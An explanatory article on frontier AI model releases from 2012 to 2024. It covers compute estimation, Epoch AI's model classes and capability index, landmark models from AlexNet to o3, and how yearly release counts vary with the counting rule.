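# Frontier AI model releases from 2012 to 2024: how the pace changed and what drove it

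## What a model release is and how models are compared

A frontier AI model is one that, when released, is among the most capable or among those that took the most computation to train. In 2012 the leading example was AlexNet, a neural network that sorted photographs into categories. By the end of 2024 the leading models included OpenAI's o1, a language model that works through mathematics and programming problems step by step before answering. Developers released far more models per year in 2024 than in 2012. It is harder to say whether leading models also came out more often, because the answer depends on which models count as leading and which event counts as the release. Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose public database covers more than 3,700 models, so its definitions strongly affect the results.

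### Parameters, training and compute

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which are produced by training rather than written by hand. During training, the developer's computers run examples through the model, compare each output with the desired one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word.

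For recent language models, this first stage, pretraining, produces only a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then adapts the base model. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. During this training, a model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other skills, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by the chief science officer of the developer Anthropic. A developer can post-train the same base model more than once, so a single pretraining run can lead to several releases.

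The usual measure of a training run's size is its training compute: the total amount of arithmetic, in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Many developers do not publish the total, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in the training run, D:

C ≈ 6ND

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of the database's documentation, explains the factor of six. To process one token, the network performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then requires a pass back through the network to work out how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or four more per parameter.

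GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and its training run covered about 300 billion tokens. The estimate is therefore

C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached, which is typically 30–50% in large runs. Enough is public about Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, to try both methods. Epoch AI's *Records* gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP from the parameters and tokens and 7.7 × 10^23 from the chip-hours. The gap of about 9% is small for a quantity that varies by many orders of magnitude across models.

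For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for any given token, N in the formula should include only the active part. If the developer trains on the same data several times, each pass adds to D. If D includes only pretraining tokens, the formula leaves out post-training. This mattered little for most models before 2025. Epoch AI estimated that o1's reasoning training probably used less than 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4o, an earlier model. But in the same analysis, Epoch AI reported that reasoning training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so a single compute total is a weaker guide to later models.

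A larger problem is that some developers don't disclose parameters, data or hardware. Epoch AI labels each entry to show how far off its figures may be, and treats the range as a 90% confidence interval. A "Confident" figure should be right within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 30. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is labeled Speculative because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about how long the training run lasted and what hardware it used. A Speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP is compatible with anything from 3 × 10^23, the compute used to train GPT-3, to 3 × 10^26, a thousand times as much. Any count of models above a compute threshold is therefore uncertain, because entries near the threshold could fall on either side of it.

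### Forms of release

Developers release models in several ways. The most limited is to publish a paper but not the model, as DeepMind did in 2022 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Epoch AI lists such models as "unreleased", but they still have a publication date and it includes them in its counts. A hosted service lets people use a model through a website or app while it runs on the developer's computers. An application programming interface (API) also keeps the model on the developer's computers, but lets other companies' software send it requests, so that they can build products on it. Developers of open-weight models let people download the parameters, under licences that range from unrestricted use to non-commercial use only.

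When a model's weights can be downloaded, outsiders can train it further and publish the result under a new name, which can add to the count of releases. In Epoch AI's database, 709 of 3,731 entries are listed as based on another model, although some of those come from the original developer.

A model can have several release dates. A developer may announce it with test results, open it to a small group some weeks later, and offer it to everyone later still. For OpenAI's first two reasoning models, Epoch AI dates a preview of o1 to 12 September 2024, the full o1 to 17 December, and its successor o3 to 16 April 2025. But OpenAI had already announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The gap is three days from the full o1 to the announcement of o3, but seven months between the first public versions of the two models. Both measurements are valid, but a series that mixes the two kinds of date will show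 changes of pace that never happened.

Epoch AI's date field holds the date of "publication, announcement, or release", so it mixes the three to some extent. Where only the year is known, the entry is dated 1 July. This has little effect on yearly counts, but it makes the database a poor source for measuring gaps of a few weeks unless each date is checked against the developer's own announcement.

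### Notable, large-scale and frontier models

Epoch AI sorts its entries into three overlapping classes, and the trend over time depends heavily on which class one counts.

A notable model meets at least one of several criteria. As Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets them out, these are:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- more than a million monthly users;
- a state-of-the-art result, usually on a recognised benchmark (a standard set of test problems with a scoring rule);
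- historical significance;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher.

Epoch AI's staff can also add a model that they judge to be equally important. About 1,100 entries currently qualify.

These criteria have changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, from 2023–24, required only 1,000 citations and had no cost criterion. The cost threshold is also designed to rise with the cost of the most expensive model. Once that reaches $300 million, a new model must cost $3 million to qualify on cost. Recent models are at a disadvantage because citations take years to build up. Epoch AI describes its coverage of language and vision models from 2010 to 2018 as less thorough than its coverage since, so some of the growth in recorded models may come from better record-keeping. When a developer releases a model in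 several sizes, Epoch AI favors the one that used the most compute, which keeps the totals well below the number of products customers see.

A large-scale model is simpler to define, as one whose training run used more than 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used about three times that much. Because the threshold is fixed and computing gets cheaper, more developers can cross it every year even if the largest training runs don't grow.

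Epoch AI calls a model a frontier model if it ranked among the largest by training compute on the day it came out. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* required a place in the top ten, and the current version of the page requires the top five. A model that ranked seventh when it came out was therefore a frontier model under the old rule but is not one now, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The label now applies to 138 entries.

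A rank rule works differently from a fixed threshold. Under the top-five rule, ten new models in a year all count if each is larger than the one before, but none counts if all ten are slightly smaller than the existing fifth-largest model, however capable they are. The yearly number of frontier models therefore depends on how often a new model is large enough to enter the top five.

None of this directly measures how well the models work. A benchmark record can qualify a model as notable, but the notable class does not rank models against each other. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for performance, because better training methods let a later model match an earlier one with less compute.

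### Putting capabilities on one scale

Scores on the same benchmark are a useful way to compare models only if the models have roughly similar abilities. Two models of different ability can both score near 0% if the benchmark is too hard for them, or near 100% if it is too easy. Models improve so fast that most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no informative benchmark in common.

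Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way round this, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a single capability number, θ. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, b, on the same scale, and a slope, a, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

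σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When θ equals b, the expected score is 50%. The curve is flat near 0% when θ is well below b and near 100% when θ is well above it.

Nobody knows the capabilities or the difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put all the benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose there is an easy benchmark and a hard one, both with a slope of 0.1. Model X is tested only on the easy one and scores 50%, so its capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty. Model Y is tested only on the hard one and also scores 50%. We can't tell from these two results alone which model is better. A third model, Z, is tested on both and scores 88% on the easy benchmark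 and 12% on the hard one. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, a(θ − b) must be 2 for the easy benchmark, so Z's capability is 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty. By the same reasoning, Z's capability is 20 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 40 points harder than the easy one, and Y is 40 points more capable than X.

In real data, the link between two models can be weak. In scores that Epoch AI published for three mathematics benchmarks, Falcon-180B, an open-weight model from 2023, has only one result, 54% on a set of school-level word problems called GSM8K. GPT-5, from August 2025, has results only on the two harder benchmarks, including 87% on a mock version of an American competition exam. GPT-4 links the two models because it has results on both GSM8K (92%) and the mock exam (1%), but the link is weak because almost any model well below the exam's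 level could score 1%. The method compensates for this by combining many such links. The original paper fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's published data, Falcon-180B has a rating of 114, GPT-4 about 126 and GPT-5 150.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and even these can shift slightly when new results come in, because all the scores are fitted together.

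The most questionable assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot, and adopted the assumption for simplicity. In their results, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a test of software repair and worse on one that involves images, while some Google models showed the reverse. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit still accounted for about 71% of the variation on average, which seems good enough to separate models several points apart but too rough to rank models that are close together. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

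In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the ECI's original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new procedure cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9% before the fit (*Methodology*). Within two weeks Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice. It matters most for the strongest models, which get the most perfect scores.

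The ECI's main drawback for a history of releases is that it begins so recently. A model needs at least four informative benchmark scores to receive a value, and few early models have them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had to add a separately calculated result for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to take the series back even to March 2022. The ECI can therefore help compare releases from 2022 to 2024, but for the ten years before that, training compute is the main common measure.

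## The landmark models, from AlexNet in 2012 to o1 and o3 in 2024

For most of the period, each model had its own test, so progress has to be followed from one model to the next. The main models fall into four periods: image recognition and games, the Transformer and the first pretrained language models, rapid growth in model size, and open competition between companies after ChatGPT. In 2012 the leading model was an image recognition contest entry from a university team, which published how it had built the model. By the end of 2024 the leading models were language models that companies sold as products, often without disclosing their size or training data.

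### Image recognition and games, 2012 to early 2017

From 2010, researchers compared image recognition systems in an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. Contestants received about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Their systems then had to label new photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. A system could offer five labels per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was correct. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

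Most vision researchers then believed that a good system had to be carefully designed by hand. Programmers wrote procedures to extract useful features from an image, and a fairly simple learning method sorted images by those features. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto describe this view in a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

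AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next team. The usual comparison slightly overstates its lead, because the 15.3% entry had trained on extra images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team's error was 16.4% with only the contest's own images, which was still about ten points ahead. Hand-designed systems seem to have been stalling. The winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, although the organisers changed some of the categories between years.

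AlexNet has eight layers and 60 million parameters. Networks of this general kind dated from the 1980s, and the paper's prologue attributes their earlier disappointments to too little labeled data and far too little computation. By 2012 ImageNet provided the data, and two graphics cards could train the network in five to six days. The team replaced the usual S-shaped response of each unit with max(0, x), which made training several times faster. To stop the network from memorising its training images, they switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step, a technique called dropout. By 2014 all the top contestants in the ImageNet competition relied on networks of this type, and the winning error had fallen to 6.7%.

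Adding more layers was the natural next step, but beyond a certain depth it made networks worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one of the same design. The shallower network's top prediction was wrong 27.94% of the time and the deeper one's 28.54%. The deeper network also made more errors on its training images, so memorising those images could not explain the gap. A deeper network can always match a shallower one if its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, but training was failing to find even that solution.

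The remedy was to make passing the input on the default. If x is the input to a small block of layers, the block normally has to learn the whole of the desired output. In the new design, which the team called a residual network or ResNet, the block learns only a correction F(x), and a shortcut adds the input back:

y = F(x) + x

If the block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push F(x) towards zero. The shortcuts required no extra parameters. They reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% but barely changed the 18-layer network's, which was 27.88%, so the deeper network was now more accurate. A combination of six such networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. The 2014 winner had 6.66%, and the best result in between was 4.82%. Adding layers did not always help, though. On a much smaller set of images, a network with 1,202 layers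 did worse than one with 110, probably because it had memorised the training set.

A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on the ImageNet task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), so by 2015 the contest was nearing the end of its usefulness. The 2017 winner's error rate was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

Language research produced fewer landmark models in these years. In 2013, Google researchers published word2vec, which learns from ordinary text to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. It became a standard component of other systems, but it could not write text or answer questions on its own.

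The most public result of the period came in Go, a board game with far too many possible positions for a computer to search exhaustively. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, built a program called AlphaGo that learned from the moves of human experts and then from millions of games against itself, as Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* describes. In January 2016 DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4-1. By Google's own account, the win surprised the program's makers as well as everyone else.

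### The Transformer and pretrained language models, mid-2017 to 2019

In early 2017 the standard tool for language was the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal summary after each word. Each step depends on the one before it, so spreading a sentence across many processors doesn't speed up training much. Information about an early word also has to be preserved through many updates to affect a much later one. Researchers had already added a mechanism called attention, which lets a network use earlier words directly, but nearly always as a supplement to recurrence.

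Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their network, the Transformer, works on all the words of a sentence at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the word's query with every word's key, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

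Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of each key and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Suppose that a sentence has three words, and that one word's query gives 2, 0 and 0 when matched with the three keys and divided by √d. The softmax turns these into weights of about 79%, 11% and 11%, so most of what the word takes in comes from the first of the three. In "The bank can ensure your money is safe", an example from Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years*, this kind of comparison lets the network use "money" to work out which sort of bank the sentence means.

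The team tested the Transformer on a standard English-to-German translation task. The score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one by a human translator. The best earlier result was 26.36, from several networks combined. A single Transformer scored 28.4 after three and a half days of training on eight processors, and used less computation than those networks.

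"Attention Is All You Need" improved translation scores by two points, but its more important result was that a language network could do without recurrence, which allowed training to spread over many processors. Until then, researchers had mostly designed a separate network for each language task, often with word vectors such as word2vec's as input. They soon began training one Transformer on general text and adapting it to each task. In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT-1, which first learned to predict the next word in a large collection of books and then received a little extra training, called fine-tuning, for each task. Google's BERT followed in October and set records on eleven language tasks. BERT learns by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, which suits it to analysing text more than to writing it.

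GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. OpenAI tested it on tasks without any fine-tuning. It wrote fairly coherent paragraphs, but it answered only 4% of a set of factual questions correctly and scored more than 35 points below the best systems on a test of conversational question answering. Unlike with earlier models, OpenAI held the largest version back for nine months because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation, and published smaller versions in the meantime.

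### Scale, 2020 to late 2022

By early 2020 the largest language models had 17 billion parameters, and some researchers doubted that further growth would help much. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can follow a long passage by having it predict the last word, which can be worked out only from the preceding sentences. A model with 17 billion parameters scored 68.0%, just 1.5 points more than one with 8 billion. A group of language researchers concluded from this that larger hardware and data sets were "not the path forward".

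OpenAI tested the opposite view with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. To isolate the effect of size, they gave all eight the same basic design and trained each on 300 billion tokens. They put each task into the text that the model had to continue, usually with a few dozen solved examples, and did no fine-tuning. This method is known as few-shot prompting. For the LAMBADA benchmark, each example was a passage with its last word left blank, followed by the missing word.

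In this format GPT-3 scored 86.4%, 18 points above the previous record. Without examples it scored 76.2%. Adding examples reduced the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, so the ability to learn from a prompt seems to have come with size. Although 43% of the test passages overlapped with GPT-3's training text, it scored 86.0% on the rest, which suggests that overlap explains little of the gain. On HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible ending to a story or set of instructions, GPT-3 scored 79.3%, below the 85.6% that a fine-tuned system had reached.

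GPT-3 changed the belief that each new task needed its own training data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples was mostly absent in GPT-2, which was over 100 times smaller but otherwise similar. Participants at a workshop on GPT-3 thought it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). One of them compared the work to building a particle accelerator because it needed many people with different skills. A bug had caused OpenAI's filter to miss some of the overlap between the training data and test questions, but the company could not afford to train the model again.

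OpenAI described GPT-3 in a 75-page paper but did not publish the model's weights. Instead, from June 2020, it let selected customers use the model through an API. GPT-3 was the first of the landmark models that a company both described in a research paper and sold as a product.

Other developers took up the same approach. Google's PaLM, from April 2022, had 540 billion parameters. A month earlier, DeepMind's Chinchilla had shown that a smaller model trained on more data could perform better for the same compute, and later developers mostly trained their models this way.

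Transformers also spread beyond language. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a biennial blind test of protein structure prediction with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and many of its predictions rivaled laboratory measurements in accuracy. OpenAI's CLIP (January 2021) learned from 400 million captioned images and could then sort ImageNet photographs about as accurately as an early ResNet, without training on any of the contest's 1.2 million labeled examples. In August 2022 Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture. They published the parameters, and the model was small enough to run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

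### Commercial rivalry, from ChatGPT to the end of 2024

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could chat with a version of GPT-3.5. It called the site a research preview and described it in a blog post, with no paper or benchmark results. A million people signed up within five days. Customers had already been able to use closely related models through the API for months. The new parts were the post-training for conversation and a web page that required no technical knowledge.

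OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its main test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Guessing earns 25%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The best earlier result was 75.2%, from a Google model with extra training for the purpose. Until then, specialised systems had usually beaten general ones on the benchmarks they were trained for, such as HellaSwag. GPT-4 beat the best specialised systems on six of the seven academic benchmarks in the report, although OpenAI had included practice problems from one of the six, a school-level mathematics benchmark, in its training data.

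Newspapers reported GPT-4's result on the American bar exam, which law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Three months earlier, Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, had tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part. It got 50.3% right, and they expected a language model to pass that part in the near future. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed the whole exam at about the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 had scored at about the 10th. A reanalysis by Martínez (2023), summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), compared GPT-4 with more representative groups and placed it lower, at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it was at the 15th percentile of attorneys. GPT-4 still passed and GPT-3.5 had failed, so the advance was large even on the lower figures.

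GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, which is what random guessing would earn on average. In programming contests it ranked below the 5th percentile. OpenAI also found that the model's exam results came mostly from pretraining, since the base model did as well on average as the post-trained one on multiple-choice questions. At the time, post-training seemed to make models more helpful and better behaved but not more able, and the obvious way to get a more able model was to pretrain a larger one.

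For the next eighteen months, competitors mainly worked to match GPT-4. Meta's Llama 2 (July 2023) was weaker, but companies could download it and use it commercially. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 with an MMLU score of 90.0%, above GPT-4's, but it got that score by sampling 32 answers to each question. With the simpler method OpenAI had used for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) scored 86.8% with the simpler method, slightly above GPT-4, but the difference was too small to mean much. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) changed more in design than in test results. A single network handled text, images and speech, and it could answer a spoken question in about a third of a second. In July, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model in GPT-4's class.

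OpenAI then took a different approach with o1, using reinforcement learning to train the model to produce a long series of intermediate steps before its answer and to notice and correct its mistakes along the way. Researchers had known since 2022 that prompting a model for intermediate steps improves its results, and o1 added training to make those steps good.

OpenAI led with results from the AIME, a mathematics exam for top performers in contests such as the AMC. Each paper has 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%, and it solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. In programming contests it reached the 89th percentile. OpenAI also reported that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time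 to work on each answer. Post-training had added a great deal of ability, contrary to the impression GPT-4 had left. The gains were uneven. They were large on contest problems, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers, but human judges did not prefer the new model over GPT-4o for some kinds of writing.

The scores above are for the full o1, but when OpenAI published them in September 2024, customers could use only a preview version, which solved about 45% of the AIME problems with one attempt each. In December, OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream, reporting 97% on the AIME and a record on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to resist memorisation, but gave access only to safety testers. A few days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the parameters of DeepSeek-V3 together with a detailed paper.

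### From papers to products, and from vision to language

The table lists 22 of these models, each dated by its first paper or public announcement. A dash in the last column means only that the table has no figure for that model.

| Date | Model | Developer | What was new | Headline result | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | Deep network trained on graphics cards | ImageNet top-5 error 15.3%; next team 26.2% | 5 × 10^17 |
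| 2013 | word2vec | Google | Word vectors learned cheaply from raw text | Solved word analogies by arithmetic on the vectors | under 4 × 10^16 |
| Dec 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft | Shortcuts that made 152 layers trainable | ImageNet top-5 error 3.57%; 2014 winner 6.66% | 1 × 10^19 |
| Jan 2016 | AlphaGo | DeepMind | Learned from human games and self-play | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 | — |
| Jun 2017 | Transformer | Google | Attention without recurrence | 28.4 BLEU; previous best 26.36 | 2 × 10^19 |
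| Oct 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | Self-play only, no human games | Beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0 | over 10^23 |
| Oct 2018 | BERT | Google | Used context on both sides of a word | Records on 11 language tasks | 5 × 10^20 |
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | Attempted tasks without fine-tuning | Records on 7 of 8 text-prediction tests | under 10^23 |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | Learned tasks from examples in the prompt | LAMBADA 86.4%; previous best 68.0% | 3 × 10^23 |
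| Nov 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | DeepMind | Accurate protein structures from sequences | Median score 92.4 out of 100 in a blind test | — |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion parameters | 85.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense | 3 × 10^24 |
| Aug 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI and partners | Open-weight image generator | Ran on home computers | — |
| Nov 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Free chat website | A million users in five days | — |
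| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Accepted images as well as text | MMLU 86.4%; previous best 75.2% | 2 × 10^25 |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta | Open weights with a commercial licence | MMLU 68.9% | 8 × 10^23 |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | Trained jointly on text, images, audio and video | MMLU 90.0% with 32 samples per question | 5 × 10^25 |
| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | First Claude generation to accept images | MMLU 86.8% | 2 × 10^25 |
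| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | One network for text, images and speech | Spoken replies in about 0.3 seconds | 4 × 10^25 |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Open weights in GPT-4's class | MMLU 88.6% | 4 × 10^25 |
| Sep 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for long reasoning | AIME 74%; GPT-4o 12% | — |
| Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Open-weight mixture of experts | MMLU 88.5% | 3 × 10^24 |
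| Dec 2024 | o3 | OpenAI | More reinforcement learning than o1 | AIME 97% | — |

The compute column also shows that developers came to disclose much less. The AlexNet paper gives enough detail to calculate training compute in two ways, from the operations in the network and from the time on the graphics cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* did both and got 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues listed the Transformer's training compute next to its scores. Their figure is about three times OpenAI's, as would be expected if they assumed the processors ran at full speed and OpenAI assumed a third of that. Brown and colleagues gave the compute for GPT-3 and its smaller versions in an appendix, along with comparable figures for BERT. For PaLM and DeepSeek-V3, the published parameter and token counts are enough to estimate compute with the 6ND formula.

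With GPT-4, OpenAI stopped disclosing the model's size, hardware, data and training method. The technical report cites both "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. The compute figure for GPT-4 is therefore very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o from their benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models that disclose it. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It does not work for o1 and o3, because their scores depend partly on how long they work on each answer, so Epoch AI lists them without a compute figure.

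The change was uneven. Meta and DeepSeek continued to publish long papers, perhaps because developers who give their parameters away have less to protect. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) examined 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and found an academic-style paper for 53 of them, though only 17 of those papers had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. These figures probably overstate how open the field was, because the 81 include only models whose compute could be estimated, which leaves out Claude 3, for example. Companies had developed 71 of the 81 on their own and universities only two, whereas a professor and two students had developed AlexNet.

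The same data show the move from games to language. The first two models above 10^23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017. The next was Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020, and no game-playing model has joined the list since. By April 2024, 69 of the 81 were language models, and another five combined language with vision. Secrecy may exaggerate language's share too, since the makers of commercial image and video generators seldom publish training details. But Rahman and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when they added models of unknown compute. Our World in Data, which counts notable models of any size, also dates the rapid growth of language systems to around 2017 and credits the Transformer. Much of computer vision moved into language models. GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-4o can all interpret photographs, the task AlexNet was built for.

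The best models of 2024 are now well behind the leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scores 44 points higher on the ECI scale than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). Many of the tests in the table can no longer measure the difference. Epoch AI counts MMLU among the nearly saturated benchmarks because o3 already scored 93% on it.

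## How many models appear each year under different ways of counting

The 22 models in that table are hand-picked, so they can't show whether the number of releases rose from year to year. That takes a count that applies one rule to every year, and the answer depends on the rule. The number of notable models rose until 2023, the number trained with more than a fixed amount of compute multiplied, and the number close in size to the largest model went up and down without a clear trend.

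### Notable models

The most widely quoted count comes from the AI Index, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It counts the notable models in Epoch AI's database by year. The *AI Index Report 2026* uses a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, which differs a good deal from the 17 March 2025 copy used in the previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*.

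| Year | Notable models, March 2025 copy | Notable models, February 2026 copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32 | 33 |
| 2015 | 28 | 29 |
| 2016 | 50 | 49 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | — | 95 |

In the newer copy, the yearly number of models rises from 33 in 2014 to 119 in 2023, an average increase of about 15% a year, with falls in 2015, 2018 and 2020. It then drops to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025.

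The drop in 2024 initially looked much larger. The 2025 edition showed the number of models falling by 42%, from 105 to 61. Stanford HAI said the exact cause was hard to pinpoint, but suggested that training runs had become larger, the technology more complex and new approaches harder to find. Eleven months later, the database held 98 models for 2024, 18% fewer than for 2023, so much of the original drop was due to missing data.

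Such a reporting lag is expected, given how the database grows. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release. It adds the others from time to time, when its staff review the literature. The lag affects university research most, because that work often needs citations to qualify, while a large commercial model can qualify on cost or benchmark scores as soon as it comes out. The March 2025 copy contained no notable model from a university alone for 2024, and Stanford HAI warned readers not to take that zero literally.

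The lag also complicates the comparison between 2024 and 2025. The 98 models for 2024 include more than a year of late additions, while the 95 for 2025 include only six weeks of them. The first counts were 61 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, a rise of more than half. Epoch AI's search and criteria may have changed between those counts, but the rise still makes claims of a continuing decline hard to support. The peak in 2023 looks a little safer. In the older copy, 2023 was about as old as 2024 is in the newer one, and its total grew by 14 between the two. If 2024 also gains 14, it will reach 112, still below the 119 for 2023.

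The newer copy has 26 fewer models for 2016 to 2020, including 14 fewer for 2018, and 59 more for 2021 to 2024. Late additions cannot explain the decreases. The most likely reason for the pattern is the change of criteria described earlier. The higher citation requirement would remove older research models, and the cost criterion would add recent commercial ones. Some of the growth in the newer column therefore probably comes from the new definition of "notable".

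### Counting each training run once

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 70 notable models for 2023, while the edition of the AI Index published within weeks of it gives 105. The main reason for the difference is that Epoch AI counted only base models, leaving out those a developer had made by post-training an existing model. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by training V3 further.

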